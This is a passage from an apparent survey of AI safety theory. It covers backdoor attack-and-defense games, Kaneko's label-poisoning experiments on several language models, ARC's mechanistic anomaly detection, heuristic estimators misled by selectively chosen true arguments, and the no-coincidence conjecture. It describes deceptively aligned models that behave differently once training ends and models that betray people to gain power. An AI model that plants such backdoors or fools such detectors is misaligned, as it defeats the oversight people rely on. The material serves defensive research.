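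The proof sets up a game in which Alice tries to plant a watermark and Bob tries to remove it. Each player may use any circuit up to their size limit, or choose among circuits at random. John von Neumann proved that a finite game of this kind has a best strategy for each side and a definite value.

If the value favors Bob, his best strategy for removing watermarks also works as a defense. He trains his own model and runs the removal strategy on the questions he receives. He reports an attack if the strategy detects one or if its answers often differ from his model's. If the value favors Alice, her questions defeat every Bob who starts from her model. She has a watermark if someone who starts from scratch can answer them, and a transferable attack if nobody with her resources can.

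The formal theorem is slightly weaker, because it doesn't guarantee one of the three at every large input size. It also doesn't show which of them a given task has. The players choose among exponentially many circuits, so the proof gives no practical way to find the best one.

Głuch and colleagues give examples of all three. They use encryption to build a task with a transferable attack, and prove that any task with such an attack is computationally complex. If a task has bounded VC dimension, Bob has a defense even against an attacker with unlimited computation. One such task also has a watermark that works against a much weaker Bob, so a task can have both a watermark and a defense.

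### Backdoors installed through poisoned labels

Kaneko considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of its training data. The attacker has a secret rule that determines which inputs are triggers, and wants the model to produce a fixed phrase on triggers and behave normally otherwise. The attacker then labels examples using the rule and trains the model on them.

Kaneko's main lemma proves the earlier point that such training has in effect learned the rule. Anyone can predict whether a new input is a trigger by giving it to the trained model and checking whether the model produces the phrase. Suppose the model misses 10% of triggers and produces the phrase on 4% of other inputs. If half of all inputs are triggers, this prediction is wrong 7% of the time. The training procedure is therefore a learning algorithm for the rule, and it is an efficient one if the training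 was efficient.

Therefore, if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, no efficient attacker can install it through labels. If an attacker does install a rule this way, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn it by running the same training. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because either it is part of the input, where the defender can read it, or it affects the model only through the labels, in which case the lemma applies.

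ARC's impossibility result assumes an attacker who writes the obfuscated circuit directly, so it doesn't apply here. An attacker who supplies only labels must rely on training to build the model, and training picks up only trigger rules that are efficiently learnable. The lemma doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights, controls the randomness used in training, or designs the training inputs to fit the secret key. The undetectable backdoors of 2022 use the first two methods.

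In the first experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, each position had a secret weight, and an input was a trigger if the weighted sum left a remainder of at least 512 after division by 1,024. The attacker trained a language model to produce the phrase on triggers, and the defender trained another copy to answer whether an input was a trigger. Both had the same number of labeled examples. The table gives their accuracy on new inputs when the attacker used 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 0.50.

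| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

With only 10 triggers, both sides also performed close to chance on the easy rule. On the hard rule, the attacker's models still scored 0.82 to 0.87 on their own training examples, so they had memorized the labels without finding the rule. With only 16 numbers, the hard rule isn't hard in the cryptographic sense. Kaneko relies on gradient-based training being unable to find it, so the experiment tests ordinary training, not every efficient algorithm.

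In a second experiment, triggers had to contain all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. For every k, the typical number of examples needed to get below 5% error was either the same for both sides or one step apart, on a scale where each step was about a factor of three. Kaneko also tried three published attacks. The attacker's accuracy was 0.86 and the defender's 0.84 for the attack based on unusual grammar, 0.79 and 0.80 for the one based on writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 for the one based on word statistics.

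The biggest limit is the need for labeled triggers. Kaneko suggests that they could come from deliberate testing or from investigating past attacks, and also tested an existing method that guesses likely triggers from the model itself. The defender tried the guesses and labeled each input by whether the model produced the phrase. This worked as well as perfect labels for one or two secret strings, and took about one step more data for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

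Even with those examples, Kaneko's theorem covers only reconstructing the trigger rule, not noticing that a model has a backdoor, finding a single trigger or removing the bad behavior. The theorem doesn't help the defender in ARC's impossibility proof, because the backdoor there has only one trigger and a labeled example of it would already be the answer.

### Who chooses the distribution, the function and the trigger

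The table compares the five definitions. For Głuch and colleagues, it describes their definition of a defense.

| | Who chooses the distribution | Who chooses the function | Who chooses the trigger | What the defender sees | What the defender must output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's game | Attacker | Attacker, from an agreed class | Chance | The function, one input, and examples labeled by that function | Accept or reject the input |
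| Undetectable backdoors | Fixed in advance | Attacker, through dishonest training | Attacker, near any given input | Queries to the model, or the whole model; the training data | Honest or backdoored |
| Oblivious defense | Nature, from a known family | Attacker, among all accurate models | Attacker | Queries to the model; sometimes clean examples | A clean label or a clean model |
| Głuch and colleagues | Fixed by the task | Defender, who trains it | Attacker | Examples from the task and the attacker's questions | Whether the questions are an attack |
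| Kaneko | Attacker | Training, on the attacker's labels | Attacker, through a secret rule | The whole model and labeled triggers | The trigger rule |

ARC's definition lets the attacker choose the distribution but not the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues noticed that theirs is almost the opposite, since the attacker chooses the trigger but not the distribution. Each restriction seems necessary in its own definition, because ARC's defender can do no better than guess if the attacker picks the trigger, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that no mitigator can work for every distribution.

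Głuch and colleagues make a similar comparison with their own definitions. The choice of distribution makes ARC's game harder for the defender, and the random trigger makes it easier, so they call the definitions "a priori incomparable". A theorem in one setting therefore doesn't automatically hold in the other. Still, VC dimension matters in both settings, and both groups use cryptography to construct cases in which defense fails.

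The defender's aim also differs. ARC's defender effectively has to work out what the original function would have returned for the input. A mitigator only has to give an answer that the attacker couldn't influence, so it can tolerate noisy labels that no function fits exactly. ARC assumes that the original function belongs to the agreed class and labels every input correctly by definition.

ARC's choice has one clear advantage for alignment, which is that its defender needs labels only from the function under suspicion, not from a trusted source. Oblivious defense assumes that the suspect model is accurate on average. Checking this takes correctly labeled examples, which people might not be able to supply for the questions that ELK is about. However, a mitigator protects even the inputs that an attacker chooses, which matters because a deceptive model's triggers would hardly be random.

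### Citations, uses and courses

Christiano and colleagues published their definition in 2025 at the Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science conference. Three groups outside ARC discuss it at some length. Goldwasser and colleagues, who were working at the same time, list five differences between it and their own definition, and Głuch and colleagues explain why the two settings are incomparable. Kaneko comes closest to using it, because Kaneko has to explain, as part of an argument about poisoning, why ARC's impossibility result doesn't apply. But none of the three proves a new theorem in ARC's game or tests a defense in it.

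The other definitions have had more direct use. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) rewrites the 2022 definition as an explicit game between a challenger and a distinguisher. It also lets the honest model come from any chosen distribution of clean classifiers, not only from the usual training procedure. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) implement the 2022 paper's white-box result in code and find no difference from clean models in their statistical tests. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) uses backdoor mitigation from the oblivious-defense paper in a study of classifiers that small changes to the input can't fool.

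University courses show a similar pattern. MIT's *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026) spent two lectures on backdoors. The notes cover undetectable backdoors and oblivious defense and refer students to Głuch and colleagues, but don't cite ARC's paper. George Mason University's *Course Overview* (2026), for a seminar on privacy and security in machine learning, lists the first five sections of the 2022 paper as required reading for the week on backdoors, but not ARC's paper. The course *Advances in Safety-Critical Machine Learning* also assigns the 2022 paper. Columbia University's *Advanced Cryptography* (2026) included a session on backdoors and adversarial examples, and asked students how the two differ in the control an attacker needs and the power the attacker gains.

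The MIT course is weak evidence about what cryptographers in general prefer, because Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan taught it and Vafa was the teaching assistant. Part of the difference is also due to age, since the 2022 paper came out two years before ARC's. But age doesn't explain why oblivious defense, which appeared at about the same time as ARC's game, already has a paper that builds on it. One likely reason is that the trigger in ARC's game is random, while someone who studies attacks on banks or tax offices expects the attacker to pick it. Few of these other researchers share ARC's interest in deceptive alignment.

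## Heuristic explanations and how an adversary could mislead them

The backdoor game has a clear winner because the original function f determines the correct output for every input. A trained AI model has no such f. ARC's broader plan, called mechanistic anomaly detection, is to find out why a model behaves well on ordinary inputs, then flag any input where the same good-looking output has a different cause. This requires a precise definition of "why", which ARC has tried to build from heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by reasoning about it without proving the answer.

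### From honest answers to explanations

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the ELK report's example of a diamond in a vault watched by cameras, but its approach doesn't use a reporter to translate the predictor's variables into human concepts. People would gather many cases in which the predictor forecasts a picture of the diamond and nobody could have tampered with the cameras. An automated search would then seek an explanation of those forecasts. The explanation would have to depend on the diamond staying in the vault, even if nobody could identify the step that represents the diamond.

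If the predictor later forecasts the same picture because a hacked camera will replay it, the old explanation doesn't account for the forecast, and the detector raises an alarm. The same check might expose a deceptively aligned model, whose reasons for an output would change once it detected that training was over.

*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), divides the plan into three steps: define an explanation formally, find explanations for a model's important behaviors, and check whether a particular output happened because of an explanation. ARC expected significant progress on the definition and the check within six months, and saw finding the explanations as the main technical risk. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with ARC's Mark Xu, described the hope that a formal theory of heuristic arguments would lead to a mathematical definition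 of a "mechanistic anomaly".

Experimenters can test detectors without waiting for a definition. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained detectors that use a model's internal features to flag test inputs substantially different from the training inputs. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none was effective for every model and task. Johnston and colleagues thought such detectors might be good enough for low-stakes uses. An unusual input can have an ordinary cause, and *MAD Agenda*, a post by a researcher outside ARC, warns against confusing mechanistic anomalies with inputs that merely differ from the training data.

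### An estimator that takes arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't expect formal proofs to provide the explanations. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that a proof about a neural network has to allow for every way the network's parts might interact, including interactions that are incidental to the behavior being explained. Proving that these incidental interactions don't matter is usually very hard. A heuristic argument instead assumes that they don't matter until someone points out one that does.

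*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) models its definition of a heuristic estimator on a proof verifier. A verifier takes a statement and a supposed proof, and gives no verdict on the statement unless the proof is valid. A heuristic estimator takes a formally defined quantity X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and always returns a number, even if the set is empty. It weighs the arguments it receives and doesn't look for new ones. It takes a set because any single argument is open to revision. If Alice gives a reason to expect a high value and Bob gives a reason to expect a low one, the estimate should reflect both.

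The default rule is the presumption of independence. If no argument shows a relationship between X and Y, the estimate of X·Y is the estimate of X times the estimate of Y.

A small circuit illustrates the rule and a correction. Three random bits z₁, z₂ and z₃ feed two gates, z₁ OR z₂ and z₂ OR z₃, and the circuit outputs 1 if both gates do. Each gate outputs 1 with probability ¾, so the first estimate is ¾ × ¾ = 56.25%. Then someone points out that both gates take z₂ as an input. If z₂ is 1, which happens half the time, both gates output 1. If z₂ is 0, both gates output 1 only when z₁ and z₃ are both 1, which adds another eighth. The corrected estimate is 62.5%, which is exact. Ignoring a shared input can cause much larger errors. In Christiano, Neyman and Xu's example, the first estimate is about 47% and the true value is 25%.

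Mathematicians already reason this way about prime numbers. Around 10,000, roughly one number in nine is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true for about one x in 85. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. Together, this and similar corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

A new argument can also overturn an estimate completely. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³, the presumption of independence predicts about three solutions with a and b up to a million, and gives a probability of 1 that some positive whole numbers satisfy the equation. That probability accounts for chance but not for the possibility of discovering a new relationship between solutions. A search up to a million finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. But a formula turns any solution into a larger one, and a more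 careful analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the estimate falls from 1 to 0.

### Six requirements and a conflict

Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six properties that a good estimator should have.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a fixed number is that number |
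| Linearity | The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y |
| Respect for proofs | If someone can prove that X is at least 0, some argument keeps the estimate at 0 or above, whatever other arguments come with it |
| Irrelevant arguments | An argument that has no bearing on X doesn't change the estimate |
| Repetition and order | Repeating or rearranging arguments doesn't change the estimate |
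| Presumption of independence | Without a reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate of X·Y is the product of the two estimates |

The properties about irrelevant arguments and independence are informal, because the paper doesn't define "irrelevant" or "a reason to think". Christiano, Neyman and Xu knew of no estimator with all six properties. The main difficulty is combining linearity with respect for proofs.

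One simple estimator accepts only proofs that X lies between two bounds, and returns the midpoint. It respects proofs but isn't linear. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything else about them. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) all lie between 0 and 1, so the estimator gives each of them ½. The four estimates add up to 2, although the products must add up to 1.

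The paper's best candidate, cumulant propagation, has the opposite problem. It works through a calculation step by step, keeping track of how certain groups of variables vary together. An argument is a list of the groups to track, and the method assumes there is no relationship within any group that isn't on the list. Suppose X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and an average square of 1, and the averages of XY and YZ are both 0.9. The average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

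1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2·(average of XZ) = −1.2 + 2·(average of XZ).

If no argument covers X and Z together, the method uses 0 for the last average and returns −1.2. But a square can't be negative, so this estimate contradicts an easy proof.

Raising every negative estimate to 0 would break linearity and discard the information that produced the estimate. In this example, a better guess for the average of XZ is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives 0.42. Christiano, Neyman and Xu don't know how to make similar guesses about larger groups of variables without an exponential amount of computation. They haven't proved that linearity and respect for proofs are incompatible.

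### Misleading with true arguments

A valid proof is safe to accept from anyone, but a true heuristic argument can make an estimate worse. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Without further information, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9 and so averages 4.5, which makes the first estimate 20 × 4.5 = 90. If someone proves that the digit for √101 is 5, the estimate becomes 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. This is further from the correct value, 78, which the estimate reaches after proofs for all twenty digits.

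Now suppose an adversary provides correct proofs, but only for digits of 5 or more. There are nine of these, and they add up to 60. The other eleven digits still count as 4.5 each, so the estimate is 109.5. An adversary can also use correct proofs to bring the estimate down to 58.5, by revealing only the digits below 5, which add up to 18.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu therefore don't require every argument to improve the estimate. They also show that three natural remedies fail.

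The first is to wait for more arguments. Consider an infinite sum whose terms are 1/x^(2/3) for x = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with a random plus or minus sign. The sum is almost certainly finite, but the positive terms alone add up to infinity. No matter how many terms the estimator already has, an adversary can push the estimate as high as they like by revealing more positive ones.

Another option is to hold a debate, in which one side argues for a high value and the other for a low one. Suppose a sum has 100 terms equal to 2 and 200 equal to −1, so its total is 0. The estimate counts each unrevealed term as 0, the average. If one debater reveals a 2 on every turn and the other reveals a −1, the estimate after 100 turns each is 200 − 100 = 100. It returns to 0 only if the second debater can then reveal the remaining 100 terms. In the paper's infinite version, the terms never run out and the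 estimate grows without limit, although the true sum is finite.

Finally, a proof that the quantity lies between −1 and 1 doesn't always help. For one such quantity, an adversary can keep moving the estimate between nearly −1 and nearly 1 forever.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu conclude that a robust estimate would have to account for how someone selected the arguments. If a person trying to push the estimate up offers only a weak argument, that suggests they couldn't find a stronger one, but the estimator can't use this information because it receives only the arguments. The researchers hope that the problem is limited to "poorly behaved" quantities, and say that it would call the whole project into question if it affected arbitrary ones. But they acknowledge that selective arguments can also cause large errors in finite sums, such as the one in the digit example, until the estimator has seen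 a large fraction of the terms.

The same paper has a condition for resisting such an adversary. It starts with a quantity X, a convincing informal argument, and the value μ that the argument supports. The estimator passes if

there is a formal version π of the argument such that, for every set of arguments that includes π, the estimate stays close to μ.

For example, SHA-256 is a widely used function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. If its outputs were random, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one 256-bit input produces all zeros. An argument that changed this figure by as little as 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in cryptanalysis. So if an adversary can change an estimator's figure by that much, the estimator has probably accepted a spurious argument.

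The condition relies on examples in which experts would be very surprised by a significant revision, rather than on a definition of "spurious". An estimator could pass any fixed list of examples by storing the answers, so Christiano, Neyman and Xu planned to keep a large private set for testing.

### Errors that nobody can predict

A good estimate should already reflect everything that follows from the arguments behind it. If those arguments showed that the next argument would probably raise the estimate, the estimate should already have been higher. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues call this the principle of unpredictable errors and express it in two formal properties. They write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π.

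The first property is iterated estimation. If Π′ is a part of Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the digit example, the estimate is 90.5 after the proof about √101. Given only that proof, the estimator should also predict that its estimate will be 90.5 after a proof about √102. The digit for √102 turns out to be 4, which lowers the estimate to 90, but the estimator could not have predicted this from the first proof.

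The second property, error orthogonality, requires that

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

whenever Π₁ and Π₂ are parts of Π. The first factor is the error in the estimate of Y, and the second is an estimate of some other quantity X. If the two were related, adding a multiple of the second to the estimate of Y would improve it. Π has to include the other two sets because otherwise the error could be predictable. Someone who has seen the proof about √101, for example, can predict that the original estimate of 90 is half a point too low.

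Neither property protects against an adversary who chooses which digits to reveal, because both apply only to a set of arguments chosen without regard to what they will show. Anyone who knows that the adversary reveals only high digits can predict that the estimate will rise, but the estimator has no way to take this into account.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues see two other weaknesses. First, a program might satisfy iterated estimation "by fiat", by detecting when it is asked about its own future estimate and returning its current one. Second, both properties concern the estimator's estimates of its own outputs, so they give little guidance on how it should estimate a simple quantity.

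They therefore also tried a property that people can check from outside. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a predictor X if the average of (Y − f(Y))·X is 0 over a chosen distribution of problems. Suppose Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers, each with an average of 0 and an average square of 1. The estimator 3c₂ is right on average, but its error is 2c₁, so anyone who knows c₁ can predict the error. The average of 2c₁·c₁ is 2, so the estimator is not accurate with respect to c₁.

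Two test problems counted against this approach. The first was to estimate the average product of several related, normally distributed variables. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues proved that computing an accurate linear estimator for this is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logic problem. The second was to estimate the permanent of a matrix, a sum of products similar to the determinant but without minus signs. An estimator that was accurate with respect to three simple predictors sometimes returned a negative permanent for a matrix of positive numbers, whose permanent must be positive. A more natural estimator avoided this but wasn't accurate. The researchers concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed.

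### Counting surprise in bits

ARC also needs a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. Jacob Hilton's surprise accounting adds up, in bits, how surprising the explanation is and how surprising the behavior remains given that explanation. An event with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so correctly guessing a fair coin flip is one bit of surprise.

In the example from the Alignment Research Center, a circuit's eight inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, each with seven AND or OR gates, and one last gate combines the two results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. The table shows the surprise of four explanations, each of which adds to the one before.

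| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| NOT gates follow a matching pattern in the two halves | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a coin flip and carries one bit of surprise. The last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so noticing it lowers the surprise to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits, per output. Describing the pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits to the explanation, one for each pair of matching connections, and raises the probability of TRUE to 78.125%. Describing the pattern of AND and OR gates adds another 7 bits, but it shows that the bottom half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the top half. One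 of the two must then be TRUE, so no surprise remains in the outputs.

This method counts a lookup table as an explanation if no other explanation has a lower total, which is reasonable. It also suggests when to stop looking for a better explanation. For example, Hilton built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and copying its negation into the bottom half, so there is no reason to expect a total much below 23.

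ARC hopes to search for explanations automatically by using gradient descent to reduce the total surprise while the model trains. Counting every free choice toward that total might discourage selective arguments, but ARC has no theorem that a low total rules out a misleading explanation. The totals also depend on an assumption about what a typical circuit looks like. For example, the last gate adds one bit only if AND and OR were equally likely. ARC has acknowledged that the choice of assumption is somewhat arbitrary and makes the method harder to formalize.

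### A former researcher's objections

After working at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025, Matolcsi (2025) set out doubts about the whole plan in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. ARC's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends these posts to readers who want to understand the objections.

Matolcsi worries most about facts that have no explanation inside the model. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the words appear together in its training data, and an explanation of the model has to include this as a brute fact. But if it also includes "the model behaves well when asked to" as a brute fact, it can't reveal deception. ARC would therefore need to decide which facts require an explanation.

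The search could also run out of computing power before it reaches anything related to deception. Suppose a model has learned separately that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its computing power trying to rediscover Newton's theory of gravity, which the model doesn't use.

Matolcsi doubts that a detector could separate harmful anomalies from harmless ones, even with good explanations. If a robber attacks with a swarm of tiny robots and the AI defends the diamond with its own swarm, the diamond stays in the vault for a very unusual reason. A detector that didn't flag this might also fail to flag a hacked camera. Deceptive alignment causes the opposite problem. If a model cooperates and later betrays people, both in order to gain power, it has arguably acted for its usual reason both times.

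ARC's proposed answer to the first of these problems relies on partly completed deceptions often looking inconsistent. If an AI tampers with only half the cameras, some will show the diamond and others won't, whereas if it completes only half of an honest defense, the cameras will still agree, even if they all show an empty vault. Matolcsi objects that a robber might also tamper with the cameras. An AI that honestly defended only half of them would then leave the same inconsistent pictures.

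ARC researchers accepted some of these criticisms. One replied to Matolcsi that a theory of heuristic arguments would be useful even without the full plan, but later agreed that no realistic use in alignment could avoid the problem of brute facts. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* doubted more generally that any results yet justified making heuristic explanations the foundation of the agenda.

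In 2026, someone who had returned to ARC gave a longer reply, saying that ARC now intends to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system and to accept brute facts only about the data. For example, it should be possible to calculate how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen, more accurately than by playing a set of test games. A single explanation, about as large as the model, would cover the model's learned structure, so the search wouldn't have to divide its effort among separate questions. The search would favor simple facts about the data, such as "Obama follows Barack", over facts like "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model.

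This position is much clearer than the one Matolcsi criticized, and it defines what would count as failure for ARC. It answers the objections about brute facts and wasted effort, at least in principle, but not those about robot swarms and power-seeking models, which would remain even if ARC had a complete explanation of the model.

### No definition of an anomaly

In 2026, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that detecting good results that have the wrong cause sounds sensible in English, but "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture". The researcher, who was not speaking for all of ARC, could not describe how such a detector would work and doubted that anyone else there could. Some colleagues remained optimistic, but the project was mostly on hold.

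The Alignment Research Center also offers only a rule of thumb for the word "mechanistic", which is never to assume that unexamined behavior resembles examined behavior. The digit example follows this rule. Proving that one digit is 5 changes the heuristic estimate for that digit only, so the estimated total rises to 90.5. A pollster might instead guess from that one digit that all twenty average 5, and estimate a total of 100.

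The table shows how much of a security game exists for the two problems.

| | Resisting selective arguments | Detecting a mechanistic anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | A program that returns an estimate | A program that receives an explanation and a new input |
| Adversary | Anyone who adds arguments | The model, or the process that trained it |
| Limits on the adversary | Arguments must be in the estimator's formal language | Not specified |
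| Rule for winning | The estimate moves far from a value that experts accept | The output has an unusual cause, which has no definition |
| Proof that a defender can win | None for any broad class of problems | None |

The problem of selective arguments is therefore fairly close to a security game. Its condition covers every set of arguments, however hard to find, whereas a cryptographer would consider only those that an efficient adversary could find. Restricting the condition in this way might allow something like a reduction. In the SHA-256 example, anyone who could move the estimate far enough should also have found a weakness in SHA-256. To prove this, researchers would first need an estimator that accepts no spurious arguments.

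Anomaly detection lacks the most basic part of a game, a rule for deciding who won. ARC has studied a special case, safe distillation, that does have one. Developers have a slow model that they trust and a fast model that they don't, both trained for the same task. An anomaly is any input on which the fast model's answer differs from the slow model's. The detector has to flag these inputs in about the time the fast model takes, so it can't run the slow one.

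This rule is as exact as the one in the backdoor game, with the slow model in place of f. Matolcsi doubts it makes the problem much easier. Suppose the slow model plays chess by examining every possible continuation and the fast one is a neural network. They often choose the same move, but it is hard to see which parts of the network would correspond to parts of the search, or how comparing them would expose a deliberate mistake.

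In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) still believes that explanations could help people train a model on the causes of its good results. He says ARC hasn't spent much time on this recently because the main obstacle is probably finding explanations at all. ARC now plans to use explanations to predict how a model will behave in new situations, including how often it would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model against those predictions. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

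## From explanations to conjectures that can be proved or refuted

ARC's six desirable properties for an estimator don't specify how accurate it has to be. Since 2025, ARC has worked from two more precise statements. The computational no-coincidence conjecture is about whether every highly surprising fact about a circuit has an explanation that a computer can check. The matching sampling principle sets an accuracy standard for estimates that use explanations.

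### An extreme coincidence in a circuit

Mathematicians believe that every digit is equally common in π, although nobody has proved it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers suggests they believe it because it would be an outrageous coincidence if, say, 3 made up 11% of the digits. He thinks such coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. In the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Eric Neyman turned this idea into a conjecture about circuits.

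The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. Each circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

A random circuit should almost never have this property. If n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so there should be about a thousand such outputs. If the outputs were independent, the chance of getting none would be about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have the property for obvious reasons, such as a circuit that flips every bit and so turns the final zeros into ones.

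According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, that receives a reversible circuit C and a string π, the advice, such that:

- for every C with property P, some π of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

Neyman suggests making "random" precise by using n² layers of gates. Each gate acts on three randomly chosen bits and is equally likely to be any of the 40,320 reversible functions of three bits.

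### Why the conjecture uses a verifier

Neyman uses a verifier, V, to avoid needing a general definition of an explanation, which nobody has. It is enough that some language for explanations exists and that a computer can quickly check what people write in it. The advice doesn't have to be efficient to find. However, V might accept strings that no one would recognize as explanations, so the conjecture could be true for an uninteresting reason.

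Neyman's first version had this problem. It used ordinary circuits with one output bit, and the coincidence was that a circuit always outputs 1. A verifier could ignore the advice, run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if it got only 1s. In the current version, a circuit may violate property P on so few inputs that random tests would miss them all. Neyman chose reversible circuits because deep random ordinary circuits often give the same output for every input, so constant output wouldn't be surprising.

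The verifier also connects the conjecture to a central question in complexity theory. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has one. Whether a circuit has property P is a coNP question, because one input that breaks the property proves the answer is "no".

Deciding whether a circuit has property P is also at least as hard as any problem in coNP. Given any circuit D with n input bits and one output bit, we can build a reversible circuit that splits its input into three parts x, y and z, leaves x and y unchanged, and flips every bit of z if D(x) is 0. If z starts as all zeros, it stays that way exactly when D(x) is 1. The new circuit therefore has property P if and only if D never outputs 1, and deciding whether a circuit never outputs 1 is coNP-complete.

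If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. The 99% requirement makes it much weaker by letting V wrongly accept some circuits. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. Whether an input breaks the property then depends only on the part that gets scrambled. That part can take 2ⁿ values when the input ends in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of breaking the property, so the property holds with probability about 37%. Since V must accept the circuits of this kind that have the property, Neyman expects that it will also have to accept some that don't.

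The conjecture is stated exactly, but it may be impossible to prove. Neyman thinks that, if true, it is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by pure chance. Researchers might still find a particular verifier that seems to work.

Refuting the conjecture would also be hard. One strange circuit wouldn't be enough, because a verifier could have that circuit built in. A critic would have to show that every efficient verifier fails, which would also prove that NP and coNP are different. A critic might find it easier to refute it under a cryptographic assumption, as Christiano and colleagues did for efficient backdoor defense.

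Neyman says a refutation might cause ARC to lose faith in the idea that neural networks are explainable and to change direction. That would be a reasonable response. However, the conjecture covers every circuit with the property, including ones that no training process would produce, so a refutation based on very artificial circuits would provide little evidence about trained networks.

### Random neural networks instead of circuits

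Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) took a step toward a version of the conjecture for neural networks in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. They needed random networks whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent, because otherwise a surprising pattern might not be a coincidence.

Whether this holds depends on the activation function, the fixed function that each neuron applies to its total input. With ReLU, a common choice that replaces negative numbers with 0, two inputs that start out uncorrelated have a correlation of about 0.32 after one layer and 0.49 after two, and it approaches 1 as the network gets deeper. Dunbar and Aaronson showed that in very wide networks with suitably scaled weights, the correlation shrinks toward 0 exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages 0 on normally distributed inputs. Subtracting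 about 0.4 from ReLU's output meets this condition.

They propose using such networks in the conjecture, where the new coincidence would be that no input from a chosen set makes every output negative. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true. They think that if it is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common, and people should expect to find them inside AI models. Their result is also limited in practice because, for most activation functions, the network's width has to grow exponentially with its depth.

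*Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, a paper from outside ARC, shows that under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself, in which the verifier makes far fewer mistakes. The author calls the assumption plausible, but it is unproven. The conjecture itself appears to remain open as of December 2026.

### Matching random sampling

The no-coincidence conjecture would guarantee that explanations exist, but ARC also wants to use them to calculate how often a model will do something catastrophic. The usual way to estimate this frequency is to run the model on random inputs, which is impractical for very rare events. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million probability. Someone who knows this structure can estimate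 each probability separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the catastrophe directly would take around 10¹⁸ samples.

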